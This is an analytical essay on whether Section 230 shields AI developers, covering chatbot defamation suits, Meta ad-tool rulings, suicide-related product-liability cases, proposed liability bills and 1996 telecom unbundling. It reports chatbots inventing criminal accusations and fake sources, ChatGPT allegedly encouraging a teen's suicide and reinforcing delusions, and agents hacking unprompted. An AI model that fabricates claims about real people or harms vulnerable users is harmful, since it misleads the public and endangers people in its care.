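How the test applies to a chatbot depends on where the harmful statement came from. Suppose someone asks about a plumber, and the chatbot shows a customer's review word for word, with a link. Existing law clearly covers this. In *Espinha v. Elite Universe* (2025), a California judge protected a website that kept up a user's accusations even though the user had agreed to remove them. In *Byrd v. Google* (2025), an Illinois judge held that Google was not the publisher of articles that appeared in its search results. The same protection should apply when a chatbot shows someone else's text unchanged.

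Whether Section 230 protects AI summaries is a harder question. The nearest older precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a Google search preview ran together text from two legal cases and so placed a man's name next to words about an unrelated child indecency case. The Sixth Circuit protected Google because it had only trimmed and displayed text from a website. An AI summary, by contrast, consists of new sentences. If it accurately repeats a newspaper's false claim, the developer has a good argument for protection, because the falsehood came from the newspaper. That argument is weaker if the software introduces the falsehood itself, by turning "accused" into "convicted" or merging two people with the same name. To tell the difference, judges would have to compare the summary with its sources, which they can do only if the system kept a record of them. The law firm Crowell &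 Moring calls the protection of such summaries, including summaries of customer reviews, an issue of first impression, meaning one that no court has decided.

A summary can also contain a made-up claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled their contracts. The state had never sued Wolf River, but according to PPC Land, former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices.

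The clearest example of AI inventing claims comes from a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including false claims that he had a criminal record and had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot. Starbuck alleged that the tools also made up their sources. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

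Section 230 fits chatbot output badly. Legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer, discussing the Starbuck case, explain why it doesn't protect AI-generated content. Section 230 shields websites partly because an injured person can still sue the author, even if the author is sometimes hard to find. No other person wrote the accusations against Starbuck, so protecting Google would leave nobody to sue. On the feature test, a chatbot is comparable to a website when it quotes, partly comparable when it summarizes faithfully, and not comparable when it makes things up.

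### Four rulings from northern California

Federal trial judges in the Northern District of California have issued most of the relevant decisions. They ruled before trial, at a stage when judges assume the facts in the complaint are true.

| Ruling | What the company's software did, according to the complaint | Decision on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Optimised the appearance of scam advertisements that used the image of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire | Not protected at this stage |
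| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Used AI to moderate users' content | Protected |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (2026) | Spread scam advertisements that other people had written | Protected |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Generated text and images for scam advertisements | Not protected at this stage |

Judge Richard Seeborg decided *Suddeth* and *Bouck* on the same day in March 2026. In both, scammers had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure people into schemes that pushed up the price of Chinese penny stocks. The investors in *Bouck* alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea into many versions with new words and pictures. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' prompts, but concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth* the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's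 algorithms had amplified the advertisements, and Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had written the false endorsements.

Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new a model writes, as opposed to material it repeats word for word. That reading goes further than the material contribution test, because a tool can add new material without contributing to what makes an advertisement unlawful. If a scammer types a promise of impossible profits and the tool adds a slogan and a picture of a sunset, the false claim still came from the scammer. Seeborg did not have to decide such a case, because the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements itself. *Forrest* is more favorable to plaintiffs, since the judge in that case accepted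 that improving an advertisement's appearance could be enough to lose Section 230 protection.

Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* in June. The investors' claim that Meta helped write false statements that led them to buy shares was in effect a claim of securities fraud, and a 1998 federal law bars large groups of investors from bringing such claims under state law. In July another judge rejected two similar suits on the same ground. Meta develops its own AI models, so *Bouck* is the closest thing to a ruling on an AI developer that invoked Section 230. But it concerned an advertising tool on a social network, and trial court decisions do not bind other judges.

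Appeals courts disagree about the related question of whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested Hamas content to users. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child was TikTok's own speech and so fell outside Section 230. If recommending someone else's video is a company's own speech, composing an answer almost certainly is too. A chatbot developer would therefore have little hope of protection in the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, which follow the Third Circuit.

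### Is the user the author?

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, think it does not cover generative AI. *Brown Political Review* reports that in 2023 both opposed extending it to chatbots, and *Reason* reports that Cox does not expect it to protect ChatGPT. Their opinion carries weight partly because they usually defend a broad reading of the law. They had just filed a brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. But their later opinion does not bind judges, and other members of Congress voted for the text without having heard it.

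Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez* that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media. He reasoned that a program that writes poems and polemics does more than pick, choose or digest other people's content. The Supreme Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Several justices were reluctant to change the accepted reading of the statute, and *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* quotes Justice Elena Kagan asking whether that was "something for Congress to do, not the Court".

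In 2023, on the website Techdirt, law professor Jess Miers made the best-known case for Section 230 protection. Miers argued that a chatbot produces no output until a user prompts it, that it draws on text other people wrote, and that it resembles search previews and autocomplete, which courts have protected. Krista Baughman, who represents Starbuck, takes the opposite view in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026).

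The argument about prompts is right in some cases. If a user asks for a news story in which a named teacher is arrested, the user came up with the defamatory claim and the model only wrote the story. But someone who asks "who is Robby Starbuck?" has not made an accusation. Users contribute more in some conversations than in others, so Section 230 could protect a developer in one suit but not in another.

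A weaker argument for protection, which its defenders sometimes make, is that a model only remixes what others have written. A model predicts each word from patterns across an enormous amount of text, and an invented accusation may appear in none of it. It's hard to call that accusation "information provided by another" when no other person provided it. According to Best Law Firms, lawyers for the family of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University argue that OpenAI is responsible for developing the information it used to train ChatGPT. That argument overreaches, because choosing among other people's texts is ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects. Their better argument is that ChatGPT communicates directly with its users and is not a passive store of other people's information.

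Image generators will test how far a user's request can shield a company. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reported that three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photographs of them into sexual images. Whoever made the request chose the victims and wanted the result, but Grok generated the unlawful part of the image. Because Section 230's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part", the user's guilt does not excuse the company. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action in which the parties were still disputing whether to move the case to Texas.

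Defenders of Section 230 also argue that no company can check every answer before a user reads it, and that a small developer could go bankrupt defending suits it would eventually win. The concern is reasonable, but suits over false statements have been rare so far. PPC Land counted Wolf River's as one of at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States in two years, although the products have hundreds of millions of users. A better reason for caution is that developers may respond to the risk by making their models refuse questions about real people and companies, including officials and businesses that deserve scrutiny.

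### Suits that turn on other law

Developers have mostly defended themselves without relying on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and got a false answer that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the journalist did not believe the claim, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company had reason to expect that particular falsehood.

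Google relied heavily on *Walters* in the Starbuck case. It argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, that anyone at Google knew they were false, or that they had caused a financial loss. It did not invoke Section 230, and it accepted, for its motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Adams let the suit continue in July 2026. Delaware judges ask only whether a plaintiff could conceivably win, and Adams noted that *Walters* had ended after both sides exchanged evidence.

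Some of the evidence in Starbuck's complaint looks weak. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and said its makers had deliberately biased it. Adams refused to rule this out without evidence about how the system works. But a chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations or to its makers' motives, so the admission is probably also made up. Starbuck's letters to Google's lawyers, sent before all 22 statements, are much better evidence that the company knew about the problem. Starbuck had earlier dropped a similar suit against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

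Plaintiffs in the suits over deaths and mental breakdowns instead argue that a company designed a dangerous product or failed to warn people about it. Section 230 is a weaker defence against such claims, even for social media companies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Their claim did not depend on what anyone had posted.

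In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with a companion chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

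Character.AI did not use Section 230 as a defence in the case. Fortune (2025) quoted a commentator who took this as a sign that AI companies doubt it would work. The choice may also have been tactical. A company that claims its chatbot's words as its own protected speech will find it harder to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided them, and after *Anderson* a judge could use the first argument to reject the second. Character.AI relied on its users' right to listen, which avoids some of this difficulty.

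In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. OpenAI has mainly disputed the facts. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. OpenAI's formal answer reportedly also listed Section 230 as a defence, but the court does not appear to have ruled on it.

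*Raine* is one of the cases that the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) assigned to a single judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed thoughts of suicide. A separate wrongful death suit, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, is in federal court before Judge Seeborg, who refused in April to pause it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). If OpenAI argues there that its users author ChatGPT's answers, it will be relying on reasoning that Seeborg rejected in *Bouck*.

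The Florida State case could give Section 230 a slightly larger role. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A duty to spot danger in a user's own messages somewhat resembles a duty to monitor other people's content, which courts often treat as barred by Section 230. But ChatGPT did not publish those messages to anyone, so a Section 230 defence would still be hard to make.

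Plaintiffs, including state attorneys general, can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing under consumer protection law. A company's advertising is its own statement, so a claim that it presented an unsafe chatbot as safe could succeed even if Section 230 covers the chatbot's answers.

### A later chance to appeal

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful to any company that invokes it. Meta faced thousands of suits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and fail to protect adolescents. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let many go ahead. Meta appealed immediately.

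A defendant who loses an early motion normally cannot appeal until the case ends. Courts make an exception where a trial would destroy the right at stake, as with some officials' immunity from being sued. Meta said Section 230 gave it that kind of immunity, citing a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" if it conflicts with the statute. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for all three judges, replied that Congress had used much plainer words when it wanted to prevent trials, for example in a law that makes companies "immune from suit and liability". The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which an appeals court can consider after the verdict. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016, and no other appeals court had directly addressed the question.

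Sophia Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the ruling will make companies of all sizes fight long, expensive cases over their users' speech. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same complaint in its headline. EPIC had supported the plaintiffs, and its *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) welcomes the result as a blow to the large technology companies.

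The critics are right about the cost, but their headlines overstate how much the ruling changes. A trial judge can still dismiss an obvious case at the start, as judges did in *Byrd* and *Suddeth*. Under the ruling, if the judge refuses, the company must hand over internal documents and perhaps go through a trial before an appeals court considers its defence, unless the trial judge permits an early appeal. Meta had asked for that permission on one group of claims, and the judge said no.

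This could delay an authoritative answer about chatbots by years. The question is new, so a cautious trial judge may well let a case continue, and many leading AI companies are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies in federal court. Companies often settle cases that would expose their internal documents, as Character.AI did before its trial.

### Munich's answer

A German court has already treated an AI summary as Google's own words. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a company's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme. According to PPC Land, the AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, claimed among other things that the businesses concerned could not be reached by phone and ignored written enquiries. Two plaintiffs sued, and the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making the false claims.

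Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges disagreed, finding that the sources did not support the claims and that the Overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. EU law protects companies that host what their users upload, but the judges regarded the Overview as Google's own statement. According to Security Management, they also denied the Overview free speech protection because an algorithm had produced it. Conway had left open in *Garcia* whether such output is protected.

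The Munich judges reached the result that the material contribution test would probably produce for an unsupported summary. German and American law differ more in what a plaintiff must prove after that. A plaintiff who asks a German court only for an order to stop does not have to show that the publisher was at fault. Starbuck, whom both sides treat as a public figure, must prove that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the risk that they were. *Walters* failed partly because OpenAI's staff knew nothing about the false answer. Since no employee reads most answers before users do, many American plaintiffs will have the same problem even if Section 230 never protects a chatbot.

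Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling. Meanwhile, it risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. Google can probably comply by not showing an Overview when someone searches for those companies. An equivalent order against a chatbot would be harder to obey, because users can draw out the same false claim with questions nobody anticipated.

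## Proposals to shield AI developers from liability

Section 230 probably does not shield developers from liability for what their chatbots make up, so a developer that wants protection from lawsuits over its product needs a new law. Some legislators have drafted bills to do this, while others have drafted bills that would make developers easier to sue. In these debates, some people cite Section 230 as the reason the American internet industry succeeded, and others as a mistake that Congress should not repeat.

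### The case for early protection

The Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* credits the law with letting countless websites and tools prosper over thirty years and warns that weakening it would entrench the largest companies. Even a lawsuit that a company is sure to win costs money. Meta can pay its lawyers for years, while a start-up with three employees may have to settle or close.

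In 2023, Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* applied this argument to AI and accused two senators who wanted to withhold Section 230 from chatbots of trying to kill the new products before they could develop. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) included a suggestion from Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows Section 230 cases, that Congress write a new immunity tailored to generative AI. His suggestion fits the existing statute better, because Section 230 may not cover a model's own words.

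A less familiar argument is that liability can discourage safety work. Techdirt's *Otherwise Objectionable*, the page for a podcast episode on Section 230 and AI, praises the law for encouraging moderation without requiring it. Before the law passed in 1996, Prodigy increased its legal risk by screening messages. An AI developer that tests its model thoroughly has a similar problem, since written warnings from its staff can become evidence for a plaintiff. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because nobody at the company had reason to expect the false statement. A law that protected developers who look for dangers and publish what they find would make testing less legally risky.

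### Did Section 230 cause the growth?

The evidence that Section 230 drove investment is thin. The law took effect for every American company at once, so economists cannot compare similar American companies with and without it. In 2019 the Copia Institute, a think tank with the same founder as Techdirt, reported that American internet companies were several times more likely than European ones to raise large investments, and presented this as evidence for Section 230. But Europe's fragmented market could also explain the gap, and a 2000 EU directive protected hosting companies until they learned that they were hosting something illegal. China holds platforms responsible for what users post and still built the world's second-largest internet industry, although it kept out many foreign competitors.

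Changes in the law are a better test of how legal rules affect investment. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that a cable company did not infringe copyright by storing customers' recorded programmes on its own servers. The economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital for cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling led to about $700 million to $1.3 billion in extra investment in American firms over two and a half years. This suggests that legal clarity attracts investment, but the case was about copyright in one young industry.

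In 2018, Congress narrowed Section 230 by removing protection from some claims about prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote. This is good evidence that companies drop features when their liability grows, as Section 230's supporters predict, but it doesn't show how much investment the original 1996 law produced.

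In a 2019 case against Amazon, a federal judge in New Jersey wrote that Section 230 "promoted or facilitated important aspects of the internet", which is a claim of about the right strength. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* quotes the opinion.

The AI industry has grown without the protection. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, investors have put money into chatbot companies without knowing whether Section 230 covers them. The law review article that quotes the New Jersey judge predicted in 2024 that rulings against AI companies would thwart the industry's growth. The *Bouck* ruling against Meta's advertising tool in March 2026 has had no such visible effect. But few suits have reached a verdict, and a large award against a chatbot developer might deter investors.

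### The case against repeating it

In *Learning From Section 230*, his March 2026 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the statute a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry but leaves open how. He points out that when Congress passed it, only 16 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not yet exist. Carson argues that a meta-law is often the last major law on its subject because it gives some people the power to resist later corrections. *Towards a Regulatory Theory of Platform Rule* makes the related point that an immunity leaves the protected companies to govern themselves.

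Critics disagree about where Section 230 went wrong. Some think Congress should have passed only the clause that protects good-faith moderation, which would have solved Prodigy's problem, and let judges work out liability for users' posts case by case. Others blame *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous AOL user had posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received a flood of abusive calls. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. Under the older rule for bookshops, AOL could have been liable because it knew about the posts, but the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected it.

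The *Zeran* court worried that if a complaint created liability, companies would delete whatever anybody complained about. AI companies have already shown signs of this. In late 2024 journalists found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim. The block presumably affected other people named Brian Hood too, but it did stop the false claim. Under *Zeran*, AOL had no legal duty to remove false claims even after someone complained.

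Carson says that because of Section 230, judges never developed ordinary rules for harms that platforms cause, and Congress found the statute almost impossible to change. The claim about Congress is mostly right. The 2018 amendment is the only major cut to the statute in thirty years, and a bipartisan bill to end Section 230 on 31 December 2025 did not pass. Carson overstates the claim about judges, who have recently allowed many suits over the design of platforms, such as the one over Snapchat's speed feature.

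Carson's weakest comparison is between Section 230 and AI preemption. Section 230 blocks lawsuits, whereas the House moratorium would mainly have blocked new statutes. He describes the preemption proposals in Congress as, in effect, a federal immunity for AI that would stop states from applying their ordinary injury law. But his own organisation's 2025 report on the moratorium listed an exception for generally applicable laws, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft, published after he testified, also preserves common-law claims. The "do not repeat Section 230" argument applies much better to bills that shield developers from suits.

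Dylan Moses, a Harvard affiliate, draws a similar lesson in "Beyond Section 230", a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law*. He argues that the hands-off approach to online content left injured people without a remedy and that the same gaps in accountability, transparency and democratic control are reappearing with generative AI. Until Congress acts, people harmed by false or faked material can try older legal claims such as defamation, product liability and public nuisance. He wants legislators to focus on transparency, partly because the First Amendment may restrict laws that target particular content. *Zeran* supports this focus, since judges and legislators set the rules for platforms before anyone had good information about the harms.

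Carson objects to shielding companies from liability without requiring anything in return, but he does not oppose every form of protection. He suggests letting agencies set liability standards by category of risk, requiring developers to carry insurance priced according to what their systems can do, and offering safe harbours to companies that submit to outside review.

### One wrong dose under two rules

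Section 230 protects a company because somebody else supplied the harmful information, while a conditional safe harbour protects it because of steps it took itself. If an AI system made a medical error, protection under Section 230 would depend on who supplied the wrong information, and protection under a safe harbour would depend on whether the developer had taken the required steps.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system for a child's dose of a drug, the system gives a figure ten times too high, and the child is badly hurt. Section 230 probably protects the developer if the system quoted the figure from a pharmacy website, even one the developer knew was unreliable, but probably not if the system made the figure up, however carefully the developer tested the model.

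Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would make the developer immune, regardless of the source of the number, if it had published three things before release: a technical description of the product, its instructions to the model, and a plain account for professionals of the product's known limits. The doctor would remain liable for malpractice.

Recklessness or wilful misconduct would end the immunity, and the developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault. For example, a developer might learn on 1 March that its system sometimes misplaces decimal points in children's doses, and publish nothing. It would normally keep its immunity if a child was hurt on 20 March, because the 30 days had not run out, but would lose it if the child was hurt in May because the doctor had no warning. The Act would not apply if a parent had asked the system at home,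 since no licensed professional was involved.

This resembles an older rule in American drug law, under which a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor usually need not warn the patient. Section 230 relied on there being someone else to sue, and here the patient can recover damages from the doctor, who normally has insurance. But the RISE Act would go further than the drug rule by also protecting a developer against claims that it designed the system carelessly.

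### The bills compared

| Bill | Effect on liability | Who and what it covers | Condition for protection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023) | Removes Section 230 as a defence | Online services, for claims involving generative AI | None; it offers no protection | Never passed; expired in January 2025 |
| RISE Act (Lummis, 2025) | Grants immunity | Developers, for errors when licensed professionals use the product for clients | Public documents, kept up to date; no recklessness | In committee |
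| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Creates a federal right to sue | Developers, and some businesses that deploy AI | None; obeying safety rules counts as evidence | In committee |
| California SB 813 (McNerney, 2025) | Offered a defence in an early version | Developers, for personal injury and property damage | Certification by an approved private body | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (Cunningham, 2026) | Grants immunity | Frontier developers, for mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms | Published safety documents; no intent or recklessness | Returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 |

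The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was a direct response to Section 230. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* explains that the bill would have waived Section 230 immunity for claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI, and that critics feared it would harm American competitiveness. The word "use" made the bill broader than its purpose, so a forum that let users tidy up their posts with an AI tool might have lost protection for accusations the users wrote themselves. Hawley tried to pass the bill without a recorded vote in December 2023, but Ted Cruz objected. Carson still recommended it to the Senate in 2026, arguing that courts do not always follow a statute's plain text.

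The RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", as Lummis said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), since it excludes consumers who use a chatbot directly. But its definition of "error" includes output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so it would protect developers from liability for some harms they should have prevented. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee.

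The AI LEAD Act, proposed in September 2025, would legally classify AI systems as products, like cars or medicines. The injured child's family could sue the developer in federal court if it had failed to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning about it. To win a claim about the design, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as checking each dose against a drug database, would have reduced the risk. They could also win without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Meeting official safety rules would help the developer's defense but not guarantee its success, and the developer could not use a contract to waive the family's rights.

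The AI LEAD Act also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could not escape liability simply because nobody had programmed what the model did. It covers harm to reputation, which would include cases like Robby Starbuck's. But the text does not mention Section 230, so a developer could still argue that someone else supplied the harmful words. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement quotes Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, saying Congress should not repeat the mistakes it made with social media. This suggests that the older fight over social media shaped support for the bill, though the bill's rules come from ordinary product law. PolicySoup lists this bill as in committee too, and both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

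SB 813 came closest to Carson's idea of protection in return for outside review. Under the early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would have given the developer a defence if a system later injured someone. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will attract more business, so whether the defence is justified depends on how well the state supervises them.

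### Illinois: from a shield to an audit

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (SB 3444), which proposed a liability shield for frontier models. It covered "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

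Even a careless developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor the model after release, but a developer that neglected this monitoring would have kept its immunity. The bill required no outside audit. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, and the models did not have to pass.

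Oddly, the threshold would have shielded a developer from ordinary lawsuits if its carelessness helped a terrorist injure 100 people, but not 99. The usual arguments for Section 230 don't support this design. A company that spends $100 million on one model is not a start-up that a single lawsuit could close, and if the model acted by itself, the victims might have no other wrongdoer to sue.

Tolomia (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported SB3444, an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. His account is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, since the shield was its central provision (PPC Land, 2026). On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to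 its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

OpenAI then endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers will have to publish safety frameworks and, from 2028, pay for annual independent audits. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the law, but it does not take away their ordinary claims.

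The two Illinois bills required similar documents. Under SB 3444, a developer that published them would have been immune from mass-casualty suits, whereas under SB 315 it only avoids a penalty. SB 315 also has a safe harbour, which lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard if that standard requires audits at least as strict. The safe harbour spares companies duplicate paperwork but leaves them responsible for any harm.

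### Washington turns against immunity

Although the Trump administration wants fewer AI rules, by September 2026 it had come out against a liability shield. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). His message to the companies was "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

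The administration's view depends on lawsuits being able to replace rules, and they may not be. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether American law covers AI agents that cause harm without instructions. Breaking into a computer is usually a crime only if it is intentional, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent does it unprompted. A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the behaviour. The AI LEAD Act's clause on unexpected behaviour would help with this.

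Other legislators want to increase developers' liability. Senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*), and a House Democrat released a draft in October that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators had already drafted a duty of care for AI companies (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

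The administration does seem willing to offer a narrower protection. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent, reports that a White House group urged federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. The proposal is closer to the airline reporting scheme that Michael Frank recommended in 2023 than to Section 230. It would make companies less afraid to tell the government about accidents, and people hurt in those accidents could presumably still sue.

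## The 1996 network-sharing rules as a lesson for AI

Liability law determines who pays when an AI system hurts someone, but it doesn't help a company that can't compete because its rivals own the models and computing power it needs. AI neutrality would entitle that company to the same terms as other customers. In 1996 Congress went much further for local telephone service, requiring established companies to rent parts of their networks to new competitors. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both draw lessons from the decade of disputes that followed.

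### Three ways into the local telephone market

For most of the twentieth century, states usually gave one company the exclusive right to provide local service in each area, because they thought the business was a natural monopoly. The Telecommunications Act ended those exclusive rights. The Supreme Court's *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999) describes the three ways in which a newcomer could then enter the market:

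- build its own network and connect it to the incumbent's, so that customers of both companies could call each other;
- buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale price and resell it;
- lease pieces of the incumbent's network and combine them into a service of its own.

The third way was unbundling, which let a newcomer rent pieces of the existing company's network. The main pieces were the local loop (the wire from a home to the telephone company's building), the switches that direct calls, and the trunk lines between switches. *Covad Communications Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2006) gives the example of Covad, a newcomer that wants to serve Washington, D.C. Verizon already has a wire to every house there, and a second set of wires might never pay for itself. Covad could rent Verizon's wires and either install its own switches or rent those too.

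Congress gave the regional Bell companies, the local monopolies split off from AT&T in 1984, a reason to cooperate. They could sell long-distance service to their local customers only after convincing the FCC that they had opened their local markets. AT&T, by then mainly a long-distance company, became one of the newcomers entering those markets.

### What a rented wire should cost

The Act required prices to reflect the cost of providing each piece and allowed a reasonable profit. But it prohibited the usual method, in which regulators add up what a company has spent and allow it a return on the total. The FCC instead told state regulators to estimate what each piece would cost with the most efficient technology currently available, assuming only that the incumbent's buildings stayed where they were. This method is called TELRIC, for "total element long-run incremental cost".

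The first row of the table below is the example the Supreme Court gave when it upheld the method in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002). An efficient loop costs $100 to build and $1 a year to run. At 10 percent interest, the $100 costs $10 a year. If the loop lasts 11 years, it loses about $9 of its value each year, so the rent is $20 a year. The second and third rows change only the loop's assumed life, using the average lives that competitive and incumbent companies applied to their equipment in 1997. The last two rows use invented building costs.

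| Loop | Running cost | Interest | Loss of value | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $100, lasts 11 years | $1 | $10 | $9 | $20 |
| Costs $100, lasts 7.4 years | $1 | $10 | $13.50 | $24.50 |
| Costs $100, lasts 14.4 years | $1 | $10 | $7 | $18 |
| Older design that cost the incumbent $200, lasts 11 years | $2 | $20 | $18 | $40 |
| New technology that costs $50, lasts 11 years | $1 | $5 | $4.50 | $10.50 |

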